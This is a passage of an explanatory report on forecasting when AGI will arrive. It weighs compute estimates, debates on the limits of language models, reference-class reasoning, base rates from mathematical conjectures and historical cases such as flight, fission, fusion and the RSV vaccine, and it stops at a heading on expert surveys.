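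Moravec expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers before 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate that matching the brain would take a tenth of that, which a $10,000 computer would reach by about 2020 or 2030. He also thought the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough by about 2008, though he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person. His figures therefore put the first fair test between the 2007 and last rows of the table.

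The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Anders Sandberg, who also commented on the 1998 paper, counted signals between groups of brain cells and got a figure a hundred times higher. Grace (2015) cites a later estimate by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for simulating the brain's individual cells, that is ten thousand times higher. Moravec thought such detail unnecessary, because an efficient program could reproduce what a thousand cells do together without simulating each one. If he was wrong, the date is later by about 13 doublings of computing power, which would take 13 years at the pace of the late 1990s, or 27 if each doubling takes two years. Grace also notes that by 2009 Moravec had changed his forecast to 20 or 30 years from then.

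### The bitter lesson

Slow computers also affected which methods people chose. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from a more general method that relies on search or learning and improves as computers get faster.

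One of Sutton's cases is a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The winners used statistical models with much less built-in knowledge of speech and did much more calculation. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision, and he calls the attempts to program in human knowledge "a colossal waste".

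Hand-coded methods were a reasonable choice at the time. A researcher with a three-year project and a one-MIPS computer couldn't wait for a faster machine, and could get better results only by adding more knowledge by hand. But if Sutton is right, the field spent most of its first forty years on methods that suited weak computers and could not have become general on powerful ones. Their failure would then be good evidence only against programming intelligence by hand.

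Sutton's list has the same weakness as Brooks's list of slow problems, because he doesn't explain how he chose the cases. All four are narrow tasks where success is easy to measure, and in each one, methods that relied on computation won. He doesn't count the times when someone applied more computation and made no progress.

Sutton's essay doesn't support the conclusion that only computing power matters, though people also draw that from it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the danger from AGI and expects it to take decades, argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that somebody still has to invent the general methods, and that the field may be as short of ideas for them as it ever was. Sutton himself believes that today's leading method is the wrong one.

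### Dreyfus and the test of a research programme

Hubert Dreyfus thought that symbolic AI would have failed on any computer. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a book expanding on his 1965 critique, attributed four assumptions to the field: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that people can write down everything they know as such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts that each make sense on their own. Dreyfus rejected all four and argued that people rely mostly on skill and on a feeling for what matters in a situation, neither of which they can spell out. If they tried to put these into rules, they would need further rules for when to apply the first ones, and so on without end.

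In the 1970s Roger Schank's group wrote a program to answer questions about simple stories. They gave it a "script" of what normally happens in a restaurant, so that it could infer that a customer who ordered a hamburger probably ate it. Dreyfus complained that the program still could not determine whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards to the table. A programmer could add that fact, but there are countless others that no one would think to add because everybody knows them.

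In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. He took the term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted to explain why scientists are sometimes right to keep a theory after its predictions fail. Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up and a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. He considered these changes acceptable so long as they lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and he called such a programme progressive. If the changes only explain failures after they have happened, the programme is degenerating.

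When Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet. They worked out where it should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that spot. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. He accused Marxists of predicting that socialist revolutions would begin in the most industrialised countries and then inventing reasons why they hadn't.

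The core belief of symbolic AI was that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. Early programs worked in tiny artificial worlds, and researchers expected to extend them to the real one. When that failed, they concluded that the programs needed more knowledge. They now predicted that systems with enough knowledge would be useful, and expert systems confirmed this in narrow fields. They also made the larger prediction that general common sense would follow. Douglas Lenat began testing this in 1984 with Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand, which he expected to take about ten years. Its staff eventually entered millions of facts and rules, but general common sense never emerged.

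Lakatos's test therefore supports Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, but not all his claims about what symbolic programs can do. Moravec mentions EQP, a program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. In mathematics, where the rules are complete and explicit, the symbolic approach was still making progress, and faster computers helped.

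Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. The hard core of its programme is the belief that such a network can learn whatever a task requires, given enough examples and computation. The programme has made new predictions that came true. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published formulas for how an LLM's errors in predicting text would shrink as its size, data and computation grew, and much larger models later improved roughly as the formulas implied. However, the formulas did not predict what the models would be able to do, which is what matters for AGI.

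The protective belt has changed as well. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes the changes in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen. The first LLMs only imitated human writing, so they could at best do what people had already shown in text. Companies then trained models to produce answers that human raters preferred, which in principle raises the limit to what a person can recognise as good. Since 2024 companies have also trained models on reasoning that led to correct answers, using problems whose answers a computer can check. This allows models to go beyond human ability wherever a reliable check exists.

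These changes are progressive by Lakatos's standard because they produced abilities that earlier models lacked. Critics can fairly reply that if every new technique counts as part of deep learning, no failure could refute it. A progressive programme can also still be heading for a limit, as in Dreyfus's comparison of early AI to trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where the climber can report progress all the way to the top.

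Lakatos's test also has no time limit. He accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that such a test gives no one a reason to abandon any programme. A funder who applied the test in 1975 would have refused to fund neural network research, as most funders did.

The success of neural networks supports about half of what Dreyfus believed. Today's LLMs can correctly answer which way the waitress walked, although nobody gave them a rule about it, and this fits his view that common sense does not come from a list of facts. But LLMs run on ordinary digital computers and have no bodies. Dreyfus suspected that a network would not generalise as people do unless it had a body, needs and desires much like ours, and LLMs have got further without these than he had reason to expect.

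### A missing idea

Another explanation is that the field lacked some basic insight and may still lack it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and reason. Evolution produced them through an enormous search that tested each design over its whole lifetime. Humans have found only a few, and those don't impress him. He tells people who see no remaining obstacle to AGI that someone still has to know how to build it, just as someone has to know how to build a bridge that holds weight.

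A missing idea excuses past failure less than a missing computer does. Researchers were trying to find ideas about intelligence, not to invent the graphics chip. Seventy years without the right ideas is therefore a failure at what they attempted, while the lack of graphics chips in 1970 is not evidence about their efforts. If Benson-Tilsen is right, more of those years were fair tests, and the argument from past failure is stronger. The lack of computers still partly excuses the failure, because some ideas are hard to find without computers to try them on. Moravec made this point in 1976, when he predicted that experiments on faster machines would often suggest improvements that theory had missed.

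Benson-Tilsen gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, but warns that these numbers are little better than guesses. His definition of AGI is more demanding than the one used in this report, since it requires a system that can transform the world by working out how to work things out. He says that computing power is growing fast but the supply of people with deep and original ideas about intelligence is not, and that many new researchers are working on variations of the same methods.

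Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if general intelligence requires a new idea, it need not be far off. Transformers appeared nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning, by his dating, sixteen. The Lindy rule then gives a 25% chance of another advance as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within about five. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent building larger models, and a new method could use the computers that companies already have. Alexander also expects laboratories to ignore other ideas while LLMs keep improving, and to try everything available once LLMs stop improving.

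His 25% is the chance of an advance of a certain size, not the chance of finding the particular idea that AGI needs. If AGI needs two or three such ideas, the odds are much worse, as in Davidson's example with several missing achievements. Alexander's last point also assumes that good proposals will be ready when LLMs stop improving, but few people and little money have gone into developing the approaches that compete with LLMs.

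### What language models may lack

The critics of LLMs agree that something is missing but disagree about what. In January 2026 Yann LeCun warned in the *New York Times* that the industry was heading for a "dead end". According to a summary by his university, NYU (2026), he wants systems that can better understand and reason about the physical world. Gary Marcus answers the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so". According to Alexander, LeCun expects that AGI may come from deep learning without LLMs, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Marcus has long favoured adding explicit symbols and rules, so part of his solution comes from the programme that Dreyfus dismissed.

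The old complaint that LLMs don't understand the physical world is partly out of date. Demski points out that they used to do badly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and that newer models get nearly every question right. But HellaSwag is all text, so a system could pass it without being able to predict what will happen next in a video or plan a series of movements, which is closer to what LeCun has in mind. His alternative is at an early stage, although he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory to pursue it.

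Sutton also calls LLMs a dead end, but for a different reason. An LLM stops learning after training, while people and animals learn throughout their lives. In his introduction to the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarises the argument as being that however large LLMs become, learning on the job will require a new design, which will make a separate training phase unnecessary. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton proposed such a design, called OaK, in which a system sets itself smaller problems and learns from them as a baby learns from toys. He described LLMs as both an example of his bitter lesson, because they improve with more computation, and a counterexample, because they depend on knowledge that humans have written down.

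Sutton's own approach, OaK, faces the same obstacle. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that OaK needs a network that can keep learning reliably, and existing networks tend either to forget what they knew or to lose the ability to learn. Sutton said researchers have needed a solution for forty years and "we don't have it yet", though he thinks some methods are promising. He therefore could not show OaK working on a large scale. Demski replies in defense of LLMs that they can already learn a good deal within a single conversation and that companies keep making those conversations longer, but he accepts that this learning is more limited than what training can do. Learning on the job is the clearest case of a named obstacle that nobody had overcome by late 2026.

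LLMs also need far more examples than people do. Demski thought this was a basic flaw of the design until he saw the results of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Entrants reached the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by making some changes to the design and training on the same text repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski answered that even this result should have been impossible under his earlier view, and that the entrants had small budgets. He guessed that a larger effort could match GPT-4, but he had no example of one. The gap between LLMs and people has narrowed, but it is not known whether it will close.

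Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed most sharply over creativity. Benson-Tilsen distinguished between copying an idea and working it out oneself, even if someone else had it first. He said a child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and later attaches the word to the idea, while an LLM gets the idea from human writing. Demski cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a new label to something it already has.

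Demski conceded at the time that LLMs could discuss textbook mathematics well, but said they made basic mistakes on slightly unusual questions. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one with a hidden error, and with newer models the errors were only harder to find. This evidence is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the rest could contain errors. Demski had also said that LLMs were weak on ARC-AGI, a series of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best score on the newest version under standard conditions rose from less than 1% in March 2026 to 63% in September.

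These results rule out the simple claim that LLMs can only repeat what is in their training data. They count less against the more careful claim in Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, that LLMs do best on tasks that are short, are easy to mark and have many examples, and that what they lack shows up mainly in work with none of those features. A computer can mark a formal proof, but people need years to find out whether a new way of thinking about a subject is useful.

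That makes his claim hard to test, and Demski complained that it resembled using God to explain whatever science can't yet explain. The sceptics could easily treat each thing LLMs can't do yet as a permanent limit, then pick another once LLMs can do it. Lakatos's test applies to them as well. Demski asked for a concrete prediction, perhaps about a test of the ability to form new analogies. A correct prediction would give the sceptics much better evidence than a list of current weaknesses.

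Reliability has been the most persistent practical complaint. In a 2026 paper discussed on Econlib, the economist Joshua Gans argues that people run into an AI system's errors just where they most need its help, because those are the gaps in what it knows. More computation makes the gaps smaller but leaves them unpredictable, so companies have to keep checking the system's work. This is a good reason to expect slower adoption, but it doesn't show that AI will never be as reliable as humans, who have unpredictable gaps too.

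During a live version of the debate, an audience member compared it to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers can fail as often as they like, since a failed attempt to improve an AI system wastes only time and money. He added that LLMs can help find the remaining fixes if they become good enough at AI research. Benson-Tilsen agreed that LLMs could speed up the work, but probably not by much more than a factor of two, because the important ideas come from long struggle and most people never have such an idea.

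Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen, who used an equally demanding definition, thought there was less than a 4% chance that the laboratories' current work would produce it by then. Investment in computing can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, so if AGI has not arrived by then, Demski will expect slower progress and have less confidence in deep learning.

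If current methods have not produced general intelligence by 2030, how much confidence Demski should lose in them depends on how he reached 60%. Suppose he started with a 75% chance that they can work and an 80% chance that, if so, they will succeed by 2030. Failure would then cut the 75% roughly in half, to 38%. If Benson-Tilsen started with a 5% chance that they can work and agreed about the 80%, failure would cut his figure to 1%, and he would hardly need to change his forecast. Both men would have to treat the years to 2030 as a much fairer test than anything the field attempted on one-MIPS computers.

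## Which past problems are comparable

An estimate based on past cases depends on which cases are treated as comparable, which is known as the reference class problem. Suppose a life insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man who climbs mountains and doesn't smoke will die within ten years. The death rate for all men of fifty gives one answer, the rate for non-smokers gives a lower one, and the rate for mountaineers gives a higher one. The man belongs to all three groups, and the mortality tables don't show which is the right one to use. The insurer can partly solve this by finding other non-smoking mountaineers of fifty. A forecaster of AGI can't do the same, because the only known attempt to build AGI is the one whose outcome is in question.

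AGI is a goal of a large research field, an invention that would transform the economy, an unsolved intellectual problem, and something enthusiasts have promised too early. Each description puts it in a different class of past cases, with a different base rate.

Alan Hájek, one of the philosophers who reviewed Davidson's report, argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability. It is usually treated as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases, but Hájek extends it to theories that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster doesn't get rid of the problem by saying that 12% is simply how confident he feels. The number needs grounds if it is to guide action, and those grounds depend on how he has classified AGI.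 Hájek's partial remedy is to make every probability conditional. The chance of AGI given that a serious field is pursuing it can differ from the chance given that it would transform society, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't settle which number to act on.

The same historical record can supply two reference classes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considers the objection that AI powerful enough to automate scientific research would make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden leap look very unlikely. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky also considers a much more skeptical starting point. If humanity's past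 and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the odds that any given one is the most important are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He thinks this century is already too unusual for those odds to be a fair starting point, and he puts the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are largely about how to read the history of technology. Believers have long chosen convenient trends. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams calculated from the doubling rate of coal production that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he extrapolates from the whole succession of technologies, where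 he sees endless growth. A sceptic can look at the same history one technology at a time and expect a plateau.

### The outside view

The usual argument for relying on past examples comes from psychology. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people tend to treat their current project as unique, forecasting from its plan (the inside view) and neglecting how similar projects turned out (the outside view). The resulting forecasts are usually too optimistic.

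In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer a full draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this, yet he had shared the group's optimism until Kahneman asked. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but no school ever used the book.

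In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and defends the outside view on more general grounds. It gives a baseline, which the forecaster adjusts for whatever is special about the case. This works, he writes, "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox had an unusually good class because he knew several teams that had attempted the same kind of task, could compare them at the same stage, and knew how each had ended. Nobody has such a class for AGI, and there is no agreement on what stage the work has reached.

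Honest optimism may also explain only some forecasting errors. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, a comment on a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, accepts most of their account but complains that they underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. This weakens the argument from past failure when it relies on missed deadlines. If a researcher promised a thinking machine in ten years because a funder wanted to hear it, the missed deadline is evidence about how people raise money and has little bearing on how hard the machine is to build.

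The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view much more, but by 2021 he wanted them to stop using the phrase. His *Taboo "Outside View"* lists what he had heard people call the outside view: extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. A well-known model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view.

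Kokotajlo objects that calling these other methods "the outside view" gives them credibility that was earned by reference classes. Someone who says "on the outside view, AGI is far away" sounds as though decades of psychological research support him, when he may only mean that AGI sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo doesn't mind people making that argument, but he wants them to state it plainly. He cites Davidson's four classes as an example of real reference classes.

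A reviewer commenting on the same page agreed that people misuse the phrase but thought a ban went much too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". They preferred to ask speakers what they meant. Another reader kept both terms to draw a looser contrast between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that the moderate version was sensible but he stood by his own.

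He makes a useful distinction between a reference class and an analogy. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. Brooks's comparison of AI with gravitational waves, fusion and P versus NP is an analogy by this standard, because it has only three cases and they share little except slow progress.

### Davidson's four classes

Davidson deals with the problem of choosing comparable cases by using several reference classes at once, some that suggest early success and some that suggest a long wait. Each helps him set the first-trial probability in his model. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report gives the results for 2036 and 2100 as of the end of 2020, counting each calendar year as one trial.

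Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. Such fields have sometimes advanced very quickly. In 1927 biologists didn't know that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. Treatments for infection were primitive in 1900, and by 1962 doctors had most of the classes of antibiotics they use today. Davidson admits that he has picked successes, but he concludes that AGI should have had between a 5% and a 50% chance of arriving in its first fifty years of effort. The lower figure gives at least a 1% chance by 2036 and 7% by 2100. The upper figure would allow 12% and 41%, so his tighter upper limits must have another source.

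One comparison class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so it can't be more likely in a given year than the whole class. If every year counted equally, two such events in 10,000 years would give a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. But Davidson again weights each year by its technological progress, which raises the chance for 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. He prefers a slightly stricter limit for AGI, 1 in 100, which gives it at most a 9% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 33% chance by 2100.

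The weighting multiplies the base rate by between 38 and 125 without adding any cases to the class. It is reasonable, but the class has only two cases, which is too few to test it.

Davidson's next class consists of other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards now. If AGI has a good chance merely because a field is pursuing it, so does every other technology in this class. If there are twenty of them, and scientists have achieved about one per decade in recent decades, then giving each a 30% chance in the next decade means expecting six successes, compared with the past rate of one. Davidson uses an argument like this to set the same limits of 9% and 33%, but he gives it little weight because it depends on several doubtful assumptions.

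The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which are relevant if AGI depends on one deep insight. This class implies a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight. The table's last column shows the four results updated for 70 years of failure instead of 64.

| Class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight | AGI in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
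|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious field | at least 1% | at least 7% | most | at least 0.9% |
| Transformative technologies | at most 9% | at most 33% | some | at most 5.6% |
| Other current ambitions | at most 9% | at most 33% | little | at most 5.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least | 4.0% |

Three of the four classes give only a limit. The fourth gives an actual estimate, but Davidson trusts it least. His central figures, 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100, are therefore judgements about where to settle between a lower and an upper limit. His overall estimates are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He acknowledges that other people would have chosen differently, and his reviewers suggested many other classes.

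The relevant comparison for the argument from past failure is with problems that able people had already attempted for decades without success. None of the four classes quite fits that description, and only the conjectures come with enough data to attempt to estimate how much longer such problems took.

### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recording when mathematicians posed each one and when, if ever, they settled it, and it updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Asya Bergal reports that about half of notable conjectures are settled within roughly a hundred years. The curve that best fits the data has a half-life of 117 years.

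The average time taken to solve the solved conjectures would be much too short an estimate, because it leaves out those that are still open. AI Impacts included them by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. If a hundred conjectures reach their fiftieth year unsolved and mathematicians settle one that year, the estimated chance of a conjecture remaining open through that year is 99%. Multiplying the yearly chances for years one to fifty gives the estimated share that remains open after fifty years. A conjecture that is thirty years old and still open counts in the first thirty of these calculations and drops out afterwards.

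The curve is exponential, which means that mathematicians resolve a constant share of the remaining conjectures each year, about 1 in 169. A conjecture that has been open for seventy years therefore has the same 5.8% chance of being resolved in the next decade as one posed today. This weakens the argument from past failure, because in the one class of problems with proper data, knowing how long people have failed doesn't help to predict when they will succeed.

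That is a little surprising, since conjectures differ in difficulty and the easy ones should be resolved first. Perhaps easy conjectures rarely become notable, or perhaps growing numbers of mathematicians with better tools offset the greater difficulty of the problems that remain. Davidson's figures for this class are lower than the curve would give (4.0% instead of 5.8% for the next decade) because he takes the starting rate from the data and then lowers it to account for past failures to develop AGI.

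Bergal warns that people may have forgotten old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short, and that conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make it look too long for conjectures in general. The fitted curve leaves out the last data point, at 750 years, where the share of conjectures still open reached zero, because the spreadsheet couldn't fit an exponential to a zero. The data also predate the AI systems that, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, have begun to settle open problems, so the old half-life may no longer apply even to mathematics.

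The bigger doubt is whether AGI belongs in this class. Goldbach's conjecture and P versus NP are much more like each other than either is like AGI. Mathematicians have seldom needed a new machine to prove a theorem, whereas on Moravec's account AI researchers had to wait decades for powerful enough computers.

### Flight, fission, fusion and a vaccine

Individual cases can't supply a base rate, but they can show how the argument from past failure would have served people at the time.

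By 1901 inventors had been working on heavier-than-air flight for about a century, counting from George Cayley's 1799 sketch of an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and separate propulsion. That summer the Wright brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and on the way home Wilbur told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. They then built a small wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes, found that the accepted figures for lift were wrong, and worked out how to steer. They flew in December 1903, having spent about $1,000 on the whole effort.

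Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine, but it crashed into the Potomac twice in the last months of 1903. After the first crash, the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wrights flew one ten weeks later. Judging the problem by the talent of those who had failed at it was misleading here because the ablest and best-funded man in the field was following a worse approach. One of the very few visitors to the Wrights' camp in autumn 1902 could have known that powered flight was close, because the brothers made hundreds of controlled glides there and lacked only an engine and propellers.

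Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms held enormous energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said publicly that anyone who expected to get power from them was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. Szilard patented the idea but couldn't find an element that behaved this way. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the experiment that turned out to show uranium splitting.

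After physicists confirmed in the spring of 1939 that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, an informed person could see that a chain reaction was a serious possibility. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942. Before 1939, nobody could have forecast this from the state of the field, and even Leo Szilard, who had thought about it more than anyone, had nearly given up. The effort also grew from a few people with small grants in the 1930s to about 130,000 people at the height of the wartime bomb project.

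Controlled fusion, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. Governments began serious programmes around 1951, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a method within two decades. At about the same time, the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to give out more energy than it takes in. Researchers have since known roughly how far they had to go. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, they improved a combined measure of these three quantities more than a thousandfold. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules back, although the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant sells electricity yet. ITER, the largest international project, is scheduled to start running on its full fuel mix in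 2039.

Low funding explains some of the delay in fusion. In 1976, American planners described several levels of funding. The highest aimed at a demonstration plant by about 1990, and the lowest might never lead to one. From the mid-1980s, the government spent less than the lowest level. Seventy-five years of fusion research therefore involved less effort than the planners thought success required, so counting the years may make the problem look harder than it is. But contemporaries who used Lawson's measure had good reason to think, correctly, that fusion was far away.

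In medicine, work on a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in babies, stalled for almost half a century. In 1966 American researchers tested a vaccine that made the disease worse. Of twenty vaccinated infants in one trial who later caught the virus, sixteen went to hospital and two died. Governments and drug companies kept trying, but every candidate failed for decades. In 2013 a team at the US National Institutes of Health mapped a protein on the virus in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. That shape collapses easily, and earlier vaccines had mostly trained the immune system on the collapsed form. The team found a way to lock the protein in its original shape, and regulators approved the first vaccines in 2023. A specialist in 2005 could not have foreseen these vaccines, but by 2014 a well-informed one could have expected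 them.

A forecaster who knew only how long a problem had been open could use Gott's rule, which gives a problem open for t years an m/(t + m) chance of being solved in the next m years.

| Problem | Failed years | What happened next | Chance the rule gave this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 102 (1799–1901) | solved within 2 years | 2% |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 30 (1903–1933) | solved within 9 years | 23% |
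| RSV vaccine | 47 (1966–2013) | solved within 10 years | 18% |
| Fusion power | 25 (1951–1976) | unsolved 50 years later | 33% |

The comparison is biased against the rule, because only someone who already knew the outcome would choose to forecast from 1901, 1933 and 2013. The rule's estimate also depends heavily on when the count starts. If serious work on flight began in 1891, when the German engineer Otto Lilienthal started making glides, the chance of success within two years rises from 2% to 17%. If it began with the Wrights' research in 1899, the chance is 50%.

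In these cases, knowing whether the key obstacle was gone was more useful than knowing how much time had passed. Success came about one year after the Wrights had a glider they could control, four years after the discovery of fission, and ten years after the mapping of the RSV protein. Nobody could have predicted those intervals from the decades of failure that came before. Fusion had no such turning point, only long, gradual progress towards the clear target set by Lawson's calculation. AGI has no equivalent calculation, so people can't agree on whether LLMs have removed the key obstacle, as the 1902 glider did, or are one more step in gradual progress like that of fusion.

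### When success looks distant until it comes

Yudkowsky (2017) drew a strong lesson from some of these stories in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. Yudkowsky thinks there will be no such alarm for AGI, so people who plan to prepare once it is clearly near are waiting for a signal that won't come.

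Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists at the centre of the work. He cites Wilbur Wright, who predicted that flight was fifty years away, and Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and three years later oversaw the first such reaction.

In a comment below the essay, a reader explains how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs come this way, the people who make them will be surprised every time, and a forecast of "decades" can be sensible two years before success. The surprise therefore proves less than it seems to, because the sensible forecast would have been the same if success had been fifty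 years away.

Selection further weakens these stories as evidence. Suppose that experts say of a hundred different problems that success is about fifty years away, and that they are right on average, because each problem has a 2% chance of being solved in any year. After two years, about four of the hundred will have been solved. The experts on those four will look as wrong as Wilbur Wright, and writers will quote them rather than the experts on the other 96. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no working vaccine, so anyone who predicted then that it would take at least fifty years has been right so far, but people are less likely to retell a prediction like that.

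The value of an expert's pessimism as evidence depends on how common it is before success compared with before further failure. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving within five years, and experts call it distant in 80% of the cases where it then arrives and 95% of the cases where it doesn't. Hearing them call it distant should lower the estimate from 5% to 4.2%. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that such dismissals are weak evidence against early success. They aren't evidence for early success, and he doesn't say they are. He argues that people will probably be about this uncertain until shortly before AGI arrives, whenever that is.

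*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and to Ord, accepts their general point that confident dismissals by eminent scientists have a poor record. But it notes that both rely on the same three cases, Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright, and disputes how well those cases support the point. Two of them are open to doubt. Wilbur made his remark at the end of a bad summer, and the story comes from a speech he gave in 1908, when he was famous and the contrast made a good anecdote. Fermi was only 90% sure, and about one in ten well-calibrated predictions made with that confidence will be wrong.

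In the discussion of that reply, one reader objected that Fermi's 10% estimate doesn't make expert forecasts reliable. Fermi had called the chain reaction a "remote possibility" and gave the number only when a colleague questioned him. If scientists who privately believe there is a 10% chance tend to say "remote" in public, outsiders can't distinguish them from colleagues who think the chance is one in a million.

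## What experts agree on and when to defer to them

Surveys avoid part of this difficulty by asking scientists for numbers. Researchers have surveyed AI experts regularly since the mid-2000s, so anyone who appeals to expert opinion about AGI can check what experts think. "The experts think AGI is a long way off" can mean that they think it is hard to build, doubt that today's methods will produce it, or expect it to take a long time. In the surveys, experts agree a fair amount about the difficulty and the methods, but very little about how long it will take.

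### Who answers, and what they answer

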